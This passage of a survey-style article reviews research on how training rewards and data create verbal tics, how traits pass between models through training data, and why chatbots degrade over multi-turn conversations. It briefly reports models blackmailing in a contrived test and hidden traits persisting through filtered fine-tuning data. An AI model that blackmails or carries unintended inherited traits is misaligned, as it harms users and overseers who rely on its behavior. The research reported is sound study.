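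Whether the preference exists is less certain. Juzek and Ward's main test, which gave a p-value below 0.01, treats all 4,039 ratings as independent, but each person rated up to 20 pairs, and someone who likes ornate prose will choose it repeatedly. Their second analysis, which allows for differences between people and between pairs, also puts the rate at 52.4%, with an implied standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. They report this result as highly significant, but they tested whether the rate differs from zero. The relevant comparison is with 50%, and the rate is only about 1.5 standard errors above that, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

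When the high-scoring abstract contained "nuanced", the word whose use had risen most, raters chose it 46.6% of the time, compared with 54.5% for the other pairs. Juzek and Ward suggest that the word may have stood out and put people off, though they noticed this pattern only after looking at the results. They also acknowledge that the two versions in a pair may have differed in sentence structure or other features of style. The experiment with raters is therefore only weak evidence of why later training increased the use of these words, although the comparison of the base and Instruct models is good evidence that it did.

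### OpenAI's investigation of the word "goblin"

A developer can examine its own rewards and training data directly. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes OpenAI's investigation of its models' growing use of goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across a few creatures asked that the check include them. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but OpenAI was not alarmed at the time.

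The habit became more noticeable with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found that it was concentrated in "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. Nerdy's standing instructions called for playful language and an appreciation of the world's strangeness. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's replies but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per reply as the rest of ChatGPT.

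The instructions could explain some of that gap, since a playful writer may well mention goblins. To find out whether training had contributed, OpenAI compared outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task without either word. A reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, giving higher scores on average to outputs with one of those words in 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI checked.

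That reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but the model also mentioned creatures without them. OpenAI tracked both conditions during training and found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in each. It concluded that the habit had spread from the Nerdy training to other replies. The same weights produce both kinds of reply, so an adjustment that makes "goblin" more probable in one setting can easily do so in another.

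OpenAI also describes how the habit can grow from one round of training to the next. A reward for playfulness makes creature metaphors more common in the model's outputs. Developers then reuse some of those outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning, and the next model learns the metaphors by imitation. OpenAI found many examples with goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

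In March 2026, OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality, and GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned goblins and gremlins less often. OpenAI also removed the reward that favored mentions of creatures and filtered creature words out of the training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before OpenAI found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality in ChatGPT, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did without that personality. OpenAI added a standing instruction to Codex, its programming assistant, to suppress these mentions.

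The evidence is strongest for the first step, that the reward favored mentions of creatures. OpenAI compared outputs for the same task, so harder or more whimsical tasks can't explain the preference. But its account doesn't give the size of the bonus or the absolute frequency of the word "goblin", and most users may not notice a 175% rise in a very rare word.

It is harder to establish that the Nerdy reward also caused the increase in other settings. Mentions of creatures would also have risen together across settings if some other part of training had favored them everywhere. An otherwise identical training run without the Nerdy reward would distinguish the two explanations. OpenAI doesn't report such a run, which would be expensive for a model of this size.

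One company's account of one word is also too little evidence to tell how common such cases are. The reward was for a deliberately eccentric personality, so the case isn't evidence that ordinary raters caused "not X but Y" or "Great question!" It does show that a reward for a general manner can favor a particular word nobody intended to reward, and that the developer may take months to notice.

The feedback loop limits what comparing training stages can show. If a researcher compared every saved copy of GPT-5.5 and found that goblins became common during supervised fine-tuning, the comparison would correctly identify the stage at which GPT-5.5 learned the habit. But the fine-tuning examples would have contained goblins because of reinforcement learning on an earlier model.

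### How habits grow and pass between models

Recent work on reinforcement learning gives a more general account of why some habits grow and others don't. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses an equation inspired by population genetics. With each batch of training, the logarithm of a behavior's weight in the model rises by:

learning constant × share of outputs with the behavior × their average advantage

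The advantage measures how much better an output scores than the other outputs for the same prompt. Suppose two opening phrases have the same average advantage, but after supervised fine-tuning, one appears in 20% of replies and the other in 0.1%. At first, the common phrase gets 200 times as much reinforcement per batch. A phrase that never appears can't be reinforced, however well it would have scored.

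The two stages therefore interact. Supervised fine-tuning can make a phrase common enough for a small reward to reinforce it, and its frequency then can't be attributed to either stage alone. A version of the equation for rewards, with its constant fitted on one run, predicted how much each part of the reward would rise across 318 runs. The correlation between predicted and actual gains was 0.79. The predictions were for reward scores, not individual phrases, so applying the equation to stock wording is still an extrapolation.

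Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, offers another framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning, mainly to help developers find the causes of misaligned behavior. In the goblin case, it is most relevant to the rise in goblin mentions under the Nerdy reward. Explaining why goblins also appeared in replies that the reward never scored requires an account of how training in one setting carries over to another.

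Experiments on the transfer of traits between models support the other half of OpenAI's feedback loop. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), researchers used text about owls to plant an owl-related trait in a model, then trained a line of ten successors only on numbers. The trait weakened but persisted without any deliberate attempt to preserve it. Averaged over three such lines, a keyword check detected it in 55.6% of the first successor's outputs and 21.1% of the tenth's, compared with none of 300 outputs from the base model.

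This makes it doubtful that filtering out creature words will be enough. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) studied traits in versions of Gemini that had been through supervised fine-tuning but no reinforcement learning. Two of these traits, confusion about the date and blackmail in a highly contrived test, came largely from the model that had written the example replies. For some small sets of prompts, deleting the examples did not remove the traits, but having a different model write the replies to the same prompts did. If verbal tics behave the same way, a developer may have to use a different model to write its examples, because examples that never mention a goblin could still pass on the habit.

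## The same task given in one message or over several

To study why a chatbot's replies get worse during a conversation, researchers give a model the same task in one message and over several. Comparing training stages can't show this directly. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) split single-message instructions into pieces. The paper first appeared in May 2025, so the models it tested are now old, but later studies reuse its method.

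### Splitting an instruction into pieces

A sharded instruction contains the same information as the original, but the user reveals it one piece at a time. One original is a school math problem about Jay, who is making snowballs for a fight with his sister. Its five pieces are as follows.

| Message | What the user reveals | Answer so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The question: how long until Jay is ready for the fight? | Unknown |
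| 2 | His opponent is his sister | Unknown |
| 3 | He makes 20 snowballs an hour | Unknown |
| 4 | He needs 60 | 3 hours |
| 5 | Two melt every 15 minutes | 5 hours |

Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour and loses eight to melting, so he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours. A model that answers after the fourth message will give three hours, which is reasonable given the messages so far. It then has to change that answer when the user mentions the melting.

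In most of the tasks, GPT-4o-mini played the user. It had the whole instruction, chose whichever piece best suited the conversation and lightly reworded it. If the model asked how fast Jay works, for example, the simulated user could reply with how much he gets done in an hour. The model was not told that the instruction would arrive in pieces. The conversation ended when the model gave a correct answer or the user had nothing left to reveal.

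Laban and colleagues prepared about 600 instructions for six tasks: writing Python functions, querying databases, issuing commands to other software, solving math problems, captioning tables and summarizing about 20 documents with citations. They tested 15 models and ran each instruction ten times in each condition, producing more than 200,000 conversations. The scores measure whether the code works or the answer is right. They don't measure whether the conversation is dull, so a model could open every reply with the same phrase without lowering its score.

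The conversations were also too short for a full context window to explain the results. All of them fit within 20,000 tokens, and most fit within 8,000.

### Separating the wording from the turns

Splitting an instruction changes its wording as well as its timing, so Laban and colleagues added a condition in which the model received all the pieces at once, as a bulleted list. GPT-4.1, one of the strongest models they tested, had the following average scores out of 100.

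| Task | Original message | All pieces in one message | One piece at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Software commands | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Table captions | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Math | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Summaries | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

Across all models, listing the pieces in one message preserved about 95% of the original performance, while revealing them over several turns lowered performance by 39% on average. This average weights every task equally, so halving a low score on summaries counts as much as halving a high score on code.

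The result for the list partly reflects how the instructions were selected. During preparation, Laban and colleagues discarded any instruction for which the list scored below 80% of the original. The comparison still shows that the models could solve the tasks from the reworded pieces.

The scoring favored the longer conversations because it counted the best answer in each one, and a model could make several attempts instead of the single attempt allowed in the other conditions. But the model didn't know which piece of the task was the last, and if it responded to that piece with a question, the conversation ended before it could answer. In a sample of conversations that the researchers checked by hand, simulation errors put the model at a disadvantage in fewer than 2%.

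Real users may give details more freely than the simulated user did. In earlier work that the paper cites, people who had to convey a complete instruction through a chat revealed all of it 34% of the time. Laban and colleagues still think they probably underestimate the problem, since real conversations contain misunderstandings and changes of direction. This is uncertain, because real users can also object to a wrong answer, which the simulated user rarely did.

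### Aptitude and unreliability

A lower average can mean that a model can no longer do some tasks or that it now does them only some of the time. To distinguish these, Laban and colleagues used the ten scores for each instruction to measure aptitude and unreliability. Aptitude is the 90th percentile of those scores, which represents a good run. Unreliability is the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles, or between a good run and a bad one. They averaged both measures over all the instructions.

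The paper illustrates this with a model that attempts each of ten tasks ten times. Its average score falls from 90 to 60 when the instructions arrive in pieces. This drop could happen in two ways.

| Condition | Result | Average | Aptitude | Unreliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One message | Always solves nine tasks, never the tenth | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| Several messages, loss of aptitude | Always solves six tasks, never the other four | 60 | 60 | 0 |
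| Several messages, loss of reliability | Solves nine tasks in six or seven runs out of ten, never the tenth | 60 | 90 | 90 |

The actual results were closer to the last row. Aptitude fell by about 15% on average, while unreliability rose by 112%. GPT-4.1's aptitude fell from 82 to 71, and its unreliability rose from 14 to 47. Strong models were much more reliable than weak ones when given the whole instruction at once, but that advantage almost disappeared when the instruction was spread over several turns.

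These measures are crude for tasks that a model either passes or fails. A model that solves a task in eight runs out of ten has an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 100, and so does a model that solves it in only two. A model could therefore become much worse at a task while its aptitude score stays the same. The increase in unreliability still shows that many failures occurred on tasks that the same model solved in other runs.

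Users may therefore benefit from trying again. Laban and colleagues recommend asking the chatbot to gather all the requirements into one message, then pasting that message into a new conversation.

### Fewer pieces, lower temperature and reminders

Splitting a task over just two messages was enough to make GPT-4o less reliable. Laban and colleagues took 31 instructions with eight pieces each and regrouped the pieces so that the user revealed them over one to eight messages. GPT-4o's unreliability rose from 19 with one message to 49 with two and 71 with eight. Laban and colleagues conclude that the number of pieces matters little once there are at least two, but GPT-4o's results suggest that it does matter. These instructions were more complicated than most in the study, so splitting a simpler request in two may be less risky.

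Lowering the temperature to zero made answers to single-message tasks much more reliable but helped little in longer conversations. GPT-4o's unreliability fell from 17.8 to 2.8 when the full instruction came in one message, but only from 41.0 to 31.8 when it came in pieces over several. Setting the simulated user's temperature to zero as well lowered the multi-message figure to 29.7. A language model's output can still vary slightly at temperature zero, and a small difference in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

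The two reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, did no better than the others. OpenAI's o3 kept 64% of its performance and DeepSeek-R1 kept 61%, which was also the average for all 15 models. Telling GPT-4o that the user might leave out information and that it could ask for clarification raised its score by only about one point.

Reminders helped more. In one version, the user repeated all the earlier pieces with each new one. In another, the user waited until the end, told the model its previous answers were wrong, listed every piece and asked it to try again. The following scores are for the four pass-or-fail tasks.

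| Condition | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All pieces in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece at a time | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| Earlier pieces repeated in every message | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| One piece at a time, then a full recap | 66.5 | 76.6 |

The recap recovered about half of the loss. GPT-4o still scored only 76.6 when the list came after its own earlier attempts, compared with 90.9 when a similar list was the whole conversation. Forgotten requirements can't explain that difference, because the last message contained everything the model needed. Either the earlier conversation interfered with the new answer, or being told that its answers were wrong made the model perform worse.

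Splitting a task over several turns does no harm when each turn can be answered on its own. Laban and colleagues gave two models a ten-sentence German document to translate, two sentences at a time. Neither model did worse than when it received the whole document at once. New sentences don't change the translation of earlier ones, whereas the detail about melting snowballs changes the entire answer.

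### Four proposed causes

Laban and colleagues examined the conversations to find what went wrong. They propose that models answer too early, rely too much on their previous attempts, give too little weight to the middle of the conversation and write replies that are too long.

The evidence on early answers comes from the math and Python tasks, because in the other tasks models nearly always attempted an answer immediately. The average score was 30.9 when the first attempt came in the first fifth of the conversation and 64.4 when it came in the last fifth. A model that answers early has to guess at missing details, and it may keep those guesses after the user has supplied the facts. But a correct answer ends the conversation. If the researchers measured timing by the turns that actually took place, every correct first attempt would fall in the last fifth, which would exaggerate the difference.

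Models' reliance on earlier attempts shows up in the length of their answers. In four tasks, final attempts were 20% to 300% longer when the instruction came over several messages than when it came in one. Even correct Python code averaged 850 characters, compared with 668 when the model received the full instruction at once. This fits the idea that models add to an old answer instead of starting again, so code for a case the user never mentioned stays in the program. The evidence is indirect, though, because extra code can have other causes.

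In the summarization task, each message introduced new documents and the summary had to cite them, so the citations showed which messages a model used. After eight messages, 20% of citations were to documents from the last message and 13% to those from the first, but only 8% each to those from the second and third. An even split would be about 12% per message. Neglect of the middle messages can't be the main cause in every case, because a task split over two messages has no middle.

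Laban and colleagues compared short and long replies from the same model on the same instruction, so differences in task difficulty can't explain the results. Shorter replies went with better scores in five of the six tasks. The exception was writing commands to other software, where longer replies scored better. In the Python task, the fifth of conversations with the shortest replies averaged 55.3, and the fifth with the longest averaged 42.5. Long replies may lower scores because they leave room for more assumptions, but a model that is already making mistakes may also write more.

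All four explanations are based on patterns in completed conversations. Removing the model's earlier replies, as Huang and colleagues did, would test them more directly.

### Whether models misunderstand the user

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that the models can do the tasks but misunderstand what the user wants. In their view, training for helpfulness makes it rational for a model to answer an incomplete request by guessing what a typical user would mean. If the user's next message is a fragment, the user may intend it as a correction while the model treats it as a sign that the guess was right.

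They express this by splitting the probability of a reply into two factors:

P(reply | conversation) = Σ P(reply | intent) · P(intent | conversation)

The sum covers everything the user might want. P(reply | intent) reflects how well the model does a task once the task is clear, and P(intent | conversation) reflects how well it works out what the task is. Liu and colleagues argue that conversation mainly damages the second factor. They add that larger models can't solve the problem, because users leave out information that no model can recover.

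The claim about missing information doesn't fit the experiment it is meant to explain. By the last message, the simulated user has revealed every piece, and models given the same pieces as a list kept about 95% of their original performance. The model's replies add text but don't remove any of the user's information. Later in the paper, Liu and colleagues write that the model usually has the facts but fails to apply them.

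Misunderstanding could still account for part of the loss, since a model may treat a user's silence about a wrong answer as approval. The recap in Laban and colleagues' experiment stated every requirement and rejected the earlier answers, which should have corrected that misunderstanding, but GPT-4o still scored 14 points lower than with the list alone.

Liu and colleagues also report that performance falls by a nearly constant 60% in models of all sizes, which they attribute to the models sharing an idea of the average user. The 60% appears to be the share of performance that the models kept. In Laban and colleagues' table, the 15 models kept between 50.5% and 66.1%, or 61% on average, so the average loss was 39%. In their introduction, Liu and colleagues give the loss as about 30%. Whatever the figure, similar losses across models wouldn't identify the cause, because any shared weakness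 could produce them.

Their proposed remedy is a mediator, a second model that rewrites the conversation as one complete request for the assistant to answer. Another model produced the rules for this rewriting by comparing failed conversations with the original instructions, using five examples from each task. Liu and colleagues tested the mediator on the four pass-or-fail tasks, with the pieces in a logical order and five runs per instruction.

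| Model | Original message | One piece at a time | With the mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.1 | 48.5 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 |

GPT-5.2's four task scores average 91.1, although the paper prints 92.7. The mediator is a useful remedy, recovering between 57% and 62% of each model's loss. Models newer than those in the original study had the same problem, including one that reasons before it answers.

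The mediator changes two things at once. It makes the request clearer, and it keeps the assistant's earlier replies out of the assistant's input. Under one of the paper's rules, the mediator must take facts only from the user and ignore the AI's responses. The improvement could therefore come from removing context pollution, so it doesn't show that misunderstanding was the cause.

Other ways of condensing the history helped GPT-4o-mini much less. A summary raised its score from 53.6 to 54.7, and a memory system that retrieves facts from the conversation raised it to 56.5. Shortening the history is evidently not enough, perhaps because a summary can preserve the assistant's wrong assumptions. Liu and colleagues say the mediator can also learn individual users' habits, but they haven't tested this because the benchmark has only one kind of simulated user.

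### Users who change their minds

In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) tested newer models on conversations in which the user could correct details or switch to a related task, as well as add details. For example, the user might change New York to Brooklyn, or ask to book a restaurant after finding one. The researchers started with a benchmark task and invented a conversation that led up to it. By the last message, the user always wanted the original task, so the benchmark's own checker could grade the answer.

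The table gives the percentage of answers that GPT 5.1 and GPT 5.5 got right. The user made two changes of the kind shown, or two of each kind in the last row.

| Conversation | Math: GPT 5.1 | GPT 5.5 | Database queries: GPT 5.1 | GPT 5.5 | Web research: GPT 5.1 | GPT 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One message | 98.0 | 99.0 | 72.0 | 80.0 | 49.0 | 65.0 |
| Added details | 97.0 | 96.0 | 72.0 | 76.0 | 45.0 | 46.0 |
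| Corrected details | 96.5 | 97.0 | 72.0 | 77.0 | 47.0 | 61.0 |
| Switched tasks | 87.0 | 87.5 | 59.0 | 65.0 | 45.0 | 62.0 |
| All three | 82.0 | 80.5 | 66.0 | 71.0 | 34.0 | 57.0 |

Adding details, the change most like Laban and colleagues' original experiment, made little difference in math and database queries. The tests used 200 math problems and 100 database questions, so a drop of a few points could be due to chance. GPT 5.5's 19-point drop in web research is harder to attribute to chance.

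These results don't establish that newer models have overcome the problem. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.2, which is newer than GPT 5.1, fell from 94.5 to 69.6 in math and from 96.3 to 49.4 in database queries. Tack and colleagues' simulated user revealed fewer pieces of information and introduced them with phrases such as "I forgot to mention", which indicate how to treat the new information. These differences may have made the messages harder to misread, but neither paper tests this explanation.

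Switching tasks caused most of the loss in math and database queries. After a switch, the model has to drop the old question but keep the details that still apply. When Tack and colleagues asked GPT 5.1 to state what the user currently wanted, its answer was right 98% of the time after two added details but 82% after two switches.

They also tried restating the user's current request and all relevant details at every turn. With two task switches, this raised GPT 5.5's accuracy on database queries from 65% to 75%, compared with 80% for a single message. This is stronger evidence for Liu and colleagues' explanation than the mediator result, because the model's earlier replies remained in its input. The remaining five-point gap could be due to interference from those replies or to chance.

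Some models barely declined on a coding benchmark, even with all three kinds of change. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 86% to 84%, and DeepSeek V3.2 stayed at 76%. GPT 5.1, Grok 4.20 and Mistral Large 3 fell to zero, but Tack and colleagues explain that several agents, including GPT 5.1, reached their limit of 100 tool calls per turn. DeepSeek's limit was 200. With only 50 coding tasks and unequal limits, neither the drops to zero nor the small declines reliably measure how well a model follows a conversation.

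### Searching for information during a conversation

Many chatbots search a collection of documents before they answer, so the user's phrasing also affects which documents they find. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, Handa and Azad (2026) split 750 questions that require several facts across several messages and simulated 1.5 million conversations with ten models and seven search methods. They scored answers from 0 to 100 by how well the words matched the correct answer. Splitting the questions lowered the average score by 11.7% when the search used all of the user's messages so far, and by 16.3% when it used only the latest message.

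As in the original experiment, one condition presented all the pieces in a single message. The difference between that condition and the original question shows the effect of rewording, and any further difference when the pieces are spread over several messages shows the effect of the turns. Negative losses in the table are gains.

| Search method | Score for original question | Loss from rewording | Further loss over several turns | Total loss |
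|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25, which matches keywords | 36.5 | 11.7 | −5.2 | 6.5 |
| Dense search, which matches meaning | 45.4 | 7.2 | −1.2 | 6.0 |
| HippoRAG, which links names and facts in a graph | 45.6 | 1.4 | 3.4 | 4.8 |
| Average of all seven methods | 43.6 | 5.8 | −0.6 | 5.1 |
| No search | 23.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 4.0 |

With search, rewording the question accounts for the entire loss on average, which is very different from Laban and colleagues' result. Spreading the question over several turns may still do some harm that the extra searches offset, because each message triggers a new search that can find documents the previous one missed. Without search, spreading the question over several turns lowered the score by another 1.5 points.

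Handa and Azad argue that models often have the evidence they need but fail to combine it. When both versions of a conversation found all the relevant documents, the multi-turn version still scored 11.6 points lower. Their description of the setup suggests a simpler explanation for part of this gap. At each turn, the model receives the earlier messages but only the documents from the current search. A fact from a document found two turns ago may therefore be missing from its input unless one of its own replies included it.

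Unreliability rose by 47% with search, while aptitude fell by only 1.9 points. OpenAI's 5.6 Luna had the highest scores but lost 5.4 points on average, while Google's Gemma-4-31B lost only 0.7. Gemma's unreliability still nearly doubled, so its scores varied more between runs.

### Code that stops working

In programming, a later reply can break something that an earlier one got right. *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 542 Python tasks. After the model wrote a function, the researchers sent seven more messages asking for changes such as rejecting invalid input, accepting numbers written as text and storing previous results, while preserving everything that already worked. They reran the original tests after every reply.

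All six models got worse. In 40% to 73% of tasks, depending on the model, some behavior that had worked at the start stopped working. GPT-4o passed an average of 90.2% of the tests after the first message and 72.4% after the eighth. DeepSeek-V3 fell from 87.6% to 75.8%, and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B fell from 76.1% to 31.6%. The largest drops usually followed the requests to check the input or accept more kinds of input.

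Ma and colleagues classified 384 failures by hand. In 55.7% of them, the new code conflicted with earlier requirements, and 21.1% involved lost context. In the most common type of conflict, 28.6% of all failures, the model added checks so strict that the program rejected input it had previously accepted. A model can make this mistake without losing any context, because it may not account for how the new code affects the old.

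The study has no condition in which a model receives all eight requests in one message, so it can't separate the effect of the conversation from the difficulty of writing a program that satisfies every request. Most of the models were also old when the paper appeared in July 2026.

Reminding the models of earlier requirements did not help consistently. Only one method improved all six models. It reran the tests after each reply and, if the new code passed fewer of them, gave the model the last working version and one more attempt. This raised DeepSeek-V3's final score from 75.8% to 87.9% and Llama's from 31.6% to 47.3%. Outside programming, few requests come with tests that a program can run after every reply.

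## What happens when a model's earlier replies are removed

Removing a chatbot's earlier replies from its input should improve its next reply if they mislead it, and worsen it if they contain something it needs. Huang and colleagues tested this on 350 real conversations of five to ten exchanges each. They took 200 from WildChat and 150 from ShareLM, both collections of recorded chats. The topics included coding, math, business and creative writing.

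### Five versions of the history

The models were Qwen3-4B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-5.2. From the second exchange onward, each model answered the user's message several times, with a different version of the history each time.

One conversation was about RMSProp, a method that adjusts the size of the changes to a neural network's weights during training. The user asked which term RMSProp calculates, then why dividing by that term helps. In the third message, the user asked whether the division would slow down a network that was still far from a good solution. A model received that message along with one of the following:

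| Version | What the model reads besides the third message |
|---|---|
| Full history | Both earlier questions and both replies |
| Summaries | Both earlier questions, each followed by a one-sentence summary of the reply |
| Last exchange | The second question and its reply |
| User messages only | Both earlier questions, each followed by a note that a response was provided |
| No history | Nothing |

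With the full history, the reply was 11,153 characters long and listed eight benefits of dividing by the term. Only two were relevant to the new question, and the rest answered the second question again. With summaries, the reply was 3,754 characters long and addressed the new question directly. Huang and colleagues picked this case from those where summaries had done better, so it doesn't show how often keeping full replies does harm.

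For the overall comparison, GPT-5 compared replies written with the full history to replies written with a shortened history, and chose a winner or a tie for quality and for staying on topic. The table shows how many of the four models did about as well with the shortened history.

| Version | Staying on topic | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 4 | 3 |
| Last exchange | 4 | 3 |
| User messages only | 2 | 1 |
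| No history | 0 | 0 |

"About as well" is a generous standard, because it allows a gap of up to 10 percentage points between the confidence intervals. Still, the summaries often worked better than the full replies, and they reduced the median length of the new replies by about 25%. Deleting the whole history clearly made the results worse.

Short histories worked partly because many messages don't depend on what came before. GPT-5 classified 36.4% of the later user messages as new requests that made sense on their own. Earlier replies helped most with follow-ups, such as a complaint that "the second one" in a list of references wasn't working.

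Some of the summaries' advantage may come from a limit on reply length. Qwen3-4B could write at most 1,024 tokens per reply, including its reasoning, and GPT-OSS-20B at most 2,048. GPT-5 criticized some of these models' replies for breaking off early, so a history that led to shorter replies may have won because more of those replies were finished.

In the main test, the "own words" of the paper's title were mostly another model's, because the earlier replies came from the logs and the WildChat logs were of conversations with GPT-4 models. These logged replies had helped DeepSeek and GPT-OSS, but when Huang and colleagues used each model's own replies instead, both models did better with the replies removed. A small model probably makes more mistakes than GPT-4, so its own replies may be less useful as context.

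### Recovering lost accuracy in math

Huang and colleagues used 103 of Laban and colleagues' sharded math problems, which have correct answers, so the result doesn't depend on a judge's taste. This time the history contained the model's own replies. Removing those replies and keeping the user's messages recovered part of the accuracy the models had lost.

One problem is to calculate how much John earns by selling planks. He has an 80-foot tree, can use 80% of it, cuts that into 4-foot logs, makes five planks from each log and sells them for $1.20 each. When Qwen3-4B had been given only the height, it treated the tree as a cylinder 10 inches across and calculated its volume. It based every later step on that volume, rounding as it went, and arrived at $97.80. With its earlier replies removed, it got 16 logs, 80 planks and the correct answer, $96.

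This supports Laban and colleagues' suggestion that models rely too much on their previous attempts. Accuracy recovered only partially, though, so something else also lowers it. The version without replies may have caused some of the remaining loss, because it included an instruction to focus only on the latest message, even though the problem was spread over several.

### Types of context pollution

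Context pollution, in which a model carries over errors, assumptions or style from its earlier replies, also occurs in ordinary chats. Huang and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 to check for it in 729 GPT-5.2 replies to messages from WildChat. Claude flagged 104 replies (14.3%), although the counts for the separate types add up to 103. Of the 150 conversations, 59 had at least one flagged reply.

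| Type | Replies | What carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Intent override | 39 | The content or approach of an earlier reply, despite a new instruction or correction |
| Code | 30 | Faulty code, or code in a language the user no longer wants |
| False facts | 27 | A false statement that the model now treats as true |
| Reasoning and style | 6 | Long-winded reasoning or a habit of style |
| Formulas | 1 | A formula that is wrong or doesn't fit the new question |

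In the invented conversation, the second recommendation of heavy curtains would be an intent override, because the chatbot repeats its first suggestion after the user has explained why it won't work. In a real example, a user asked Qwen3-4B how to call one Python function inside another, then told it to reflect on its response. The model wrote a second tutorial on the same subject. When its first tutorial was removed from the conversation, it at least attempted a reflection.

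A model can also accept a correction and apply only part of it. GPT-5.2 had written charting code that used the wrong function names and imported parts of a software library that don't exist. When the user supplied the right function names, the model replied "You're right" and used them, but it kept the invented imports. Without its earlier code in the history, it wrote the correct imports.

The six cases of carried-over reasoning and style are the closest to complaints about monotonous writing. In one conversation, Qwen3-4B's reasoning about a recipe program contained about 30 items that began with "Also", and two exchanges later it contained more than 50. The count may understate how common such repetition is, because Claude Haiku had instructions to flag only clear harm or error and would probably have ignored a chatbot that opened every reply with the same compliment.

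Not every example shows that earlier replies caused the failure. In one logged chat, GPT-4 tried to repair a program that was supposed to keep a population of 10 individuals. After successive repairs, the program kept two, then eight, then two again. The user gave up and asked for a summary to paste into a new chat. Huang and colleagues attribute the failure to the faulty repairs piling up in the history, but GPT-4 may simply have been unable to solve the problem.

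### The filler experiment

Long inputs can make a model less accurate whatever they contain. To rule out length as the cause, Huang and colleagues took the 96 flagged replies in the three largest categories and replaced all the earlier model replies with unrelated text of the same length, using random Python code for the code category and Wikipedia passages for the other two. GPT-5.2 then answered again, and Claude Haiku flagged none of the 96 new replies.

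The result is less conclusive than it looks, because the researchers reran only replies that Claude Haiku had already flagged. GPT-5.2's output varies from run to run, and Claude Haiku's average confidence in these flags was only about 0.75, so some of the faults would have disappeared in a second run even with the original history. But chance is unlikely to explain why all of them disappeared. Even if each new reply had only the average 14.3% risk of being flagged, Claude Haiku should have flagged about 14 of the 96 again.

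A bigger problem is that context pollution, by definition, comes from an earlier reply, so replacing that reply with a Wikipedia passage leaves no mistaken code or false claim to carry over. The paper doesn't say whether Claude Haiku saw the original history or the filler when it judged the new replies. If it saw the filler, a result close to zero was almost guaranteed. The new replies could also have been bad in other ways. In one, GPT-5.2 apologized for its earlier "unrelated garbage text".

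A better test would regenerate all 729 replies, flagged or not, several times with the original history and several times with filler. People who didn't know which history the model had been given would check whether each reply was correct and did what the user had last asked. The difference between the two failure rates would measure the net harm from the earlier replies.

### Rerunning conversations with and without changes

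A later experiment includes part of this control. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, on the sharded tasks. They took completed conversations, replaced every model reply before the last with the word "Acknowledged" and had the model write its final answer again. A program scored the answers.

Over 2,973 conversations, removing the model's earlier replies raised the average score only from 55.0 to 57.7 out of 100, but the effect varied widely by task and model. Scores rose by 22.3 points on issuing commands to other software and fell by 13.3 points on writing Python functions. DeepSeek V3.2 lost 14.9 points on average across the tasks, while the other four models gained. The Python scores may have fallen because a model that had already written most of a working program had to start again.

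The length of the replacement text made almost no difference. In 264 conversations, Li and colleagues tried replacing the model's earlier replies with either a single "Acknowledged" or the same word repeated to match the original reply's word count. The short version raised scores by 6.9 points and the long one by 6.8.

Li and colleagues also reran 40 of Qwen3-14B's conversations with the history unchanged, to measure the effect of a second attempt alone. Replacing the earlier replies raised the average score by 35.8 points more than the unchanged rerun did. This is the best evidence that the content of earlier replies can cause failures. Li and colleagues drew the 40 conversations from those where spreading the task over several turns had lowered the score, so the gain in a typical conversation would be much smaller.

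The researchers then replaced one reply at a time. At least one replacement improved the final answer in 63.7% of the 237 conversations with a lowered score. Each conversation had about six replies to replace, so the answer had about six chances to improve by chance alone. Compared with unchanged reruns of Qwen3-14B, 57 of 219 single replacements improved the answer, 35 made it worse and 127 made no difference.

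Predicting which replies to remove is hard. The effect of replacing a reply was almost unrelated to its distance from the end of the conversation, so deleting the oldest replies would not reliably remove the harmful ones. Huang and colleagues trained a program to predict when GPT-5.2 would benefit from its earlier replies. The predictions were weak, but relying on them kept more than 99% of the performance of the full history while using 87% of the tokens.

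### Errors that lead to more errors

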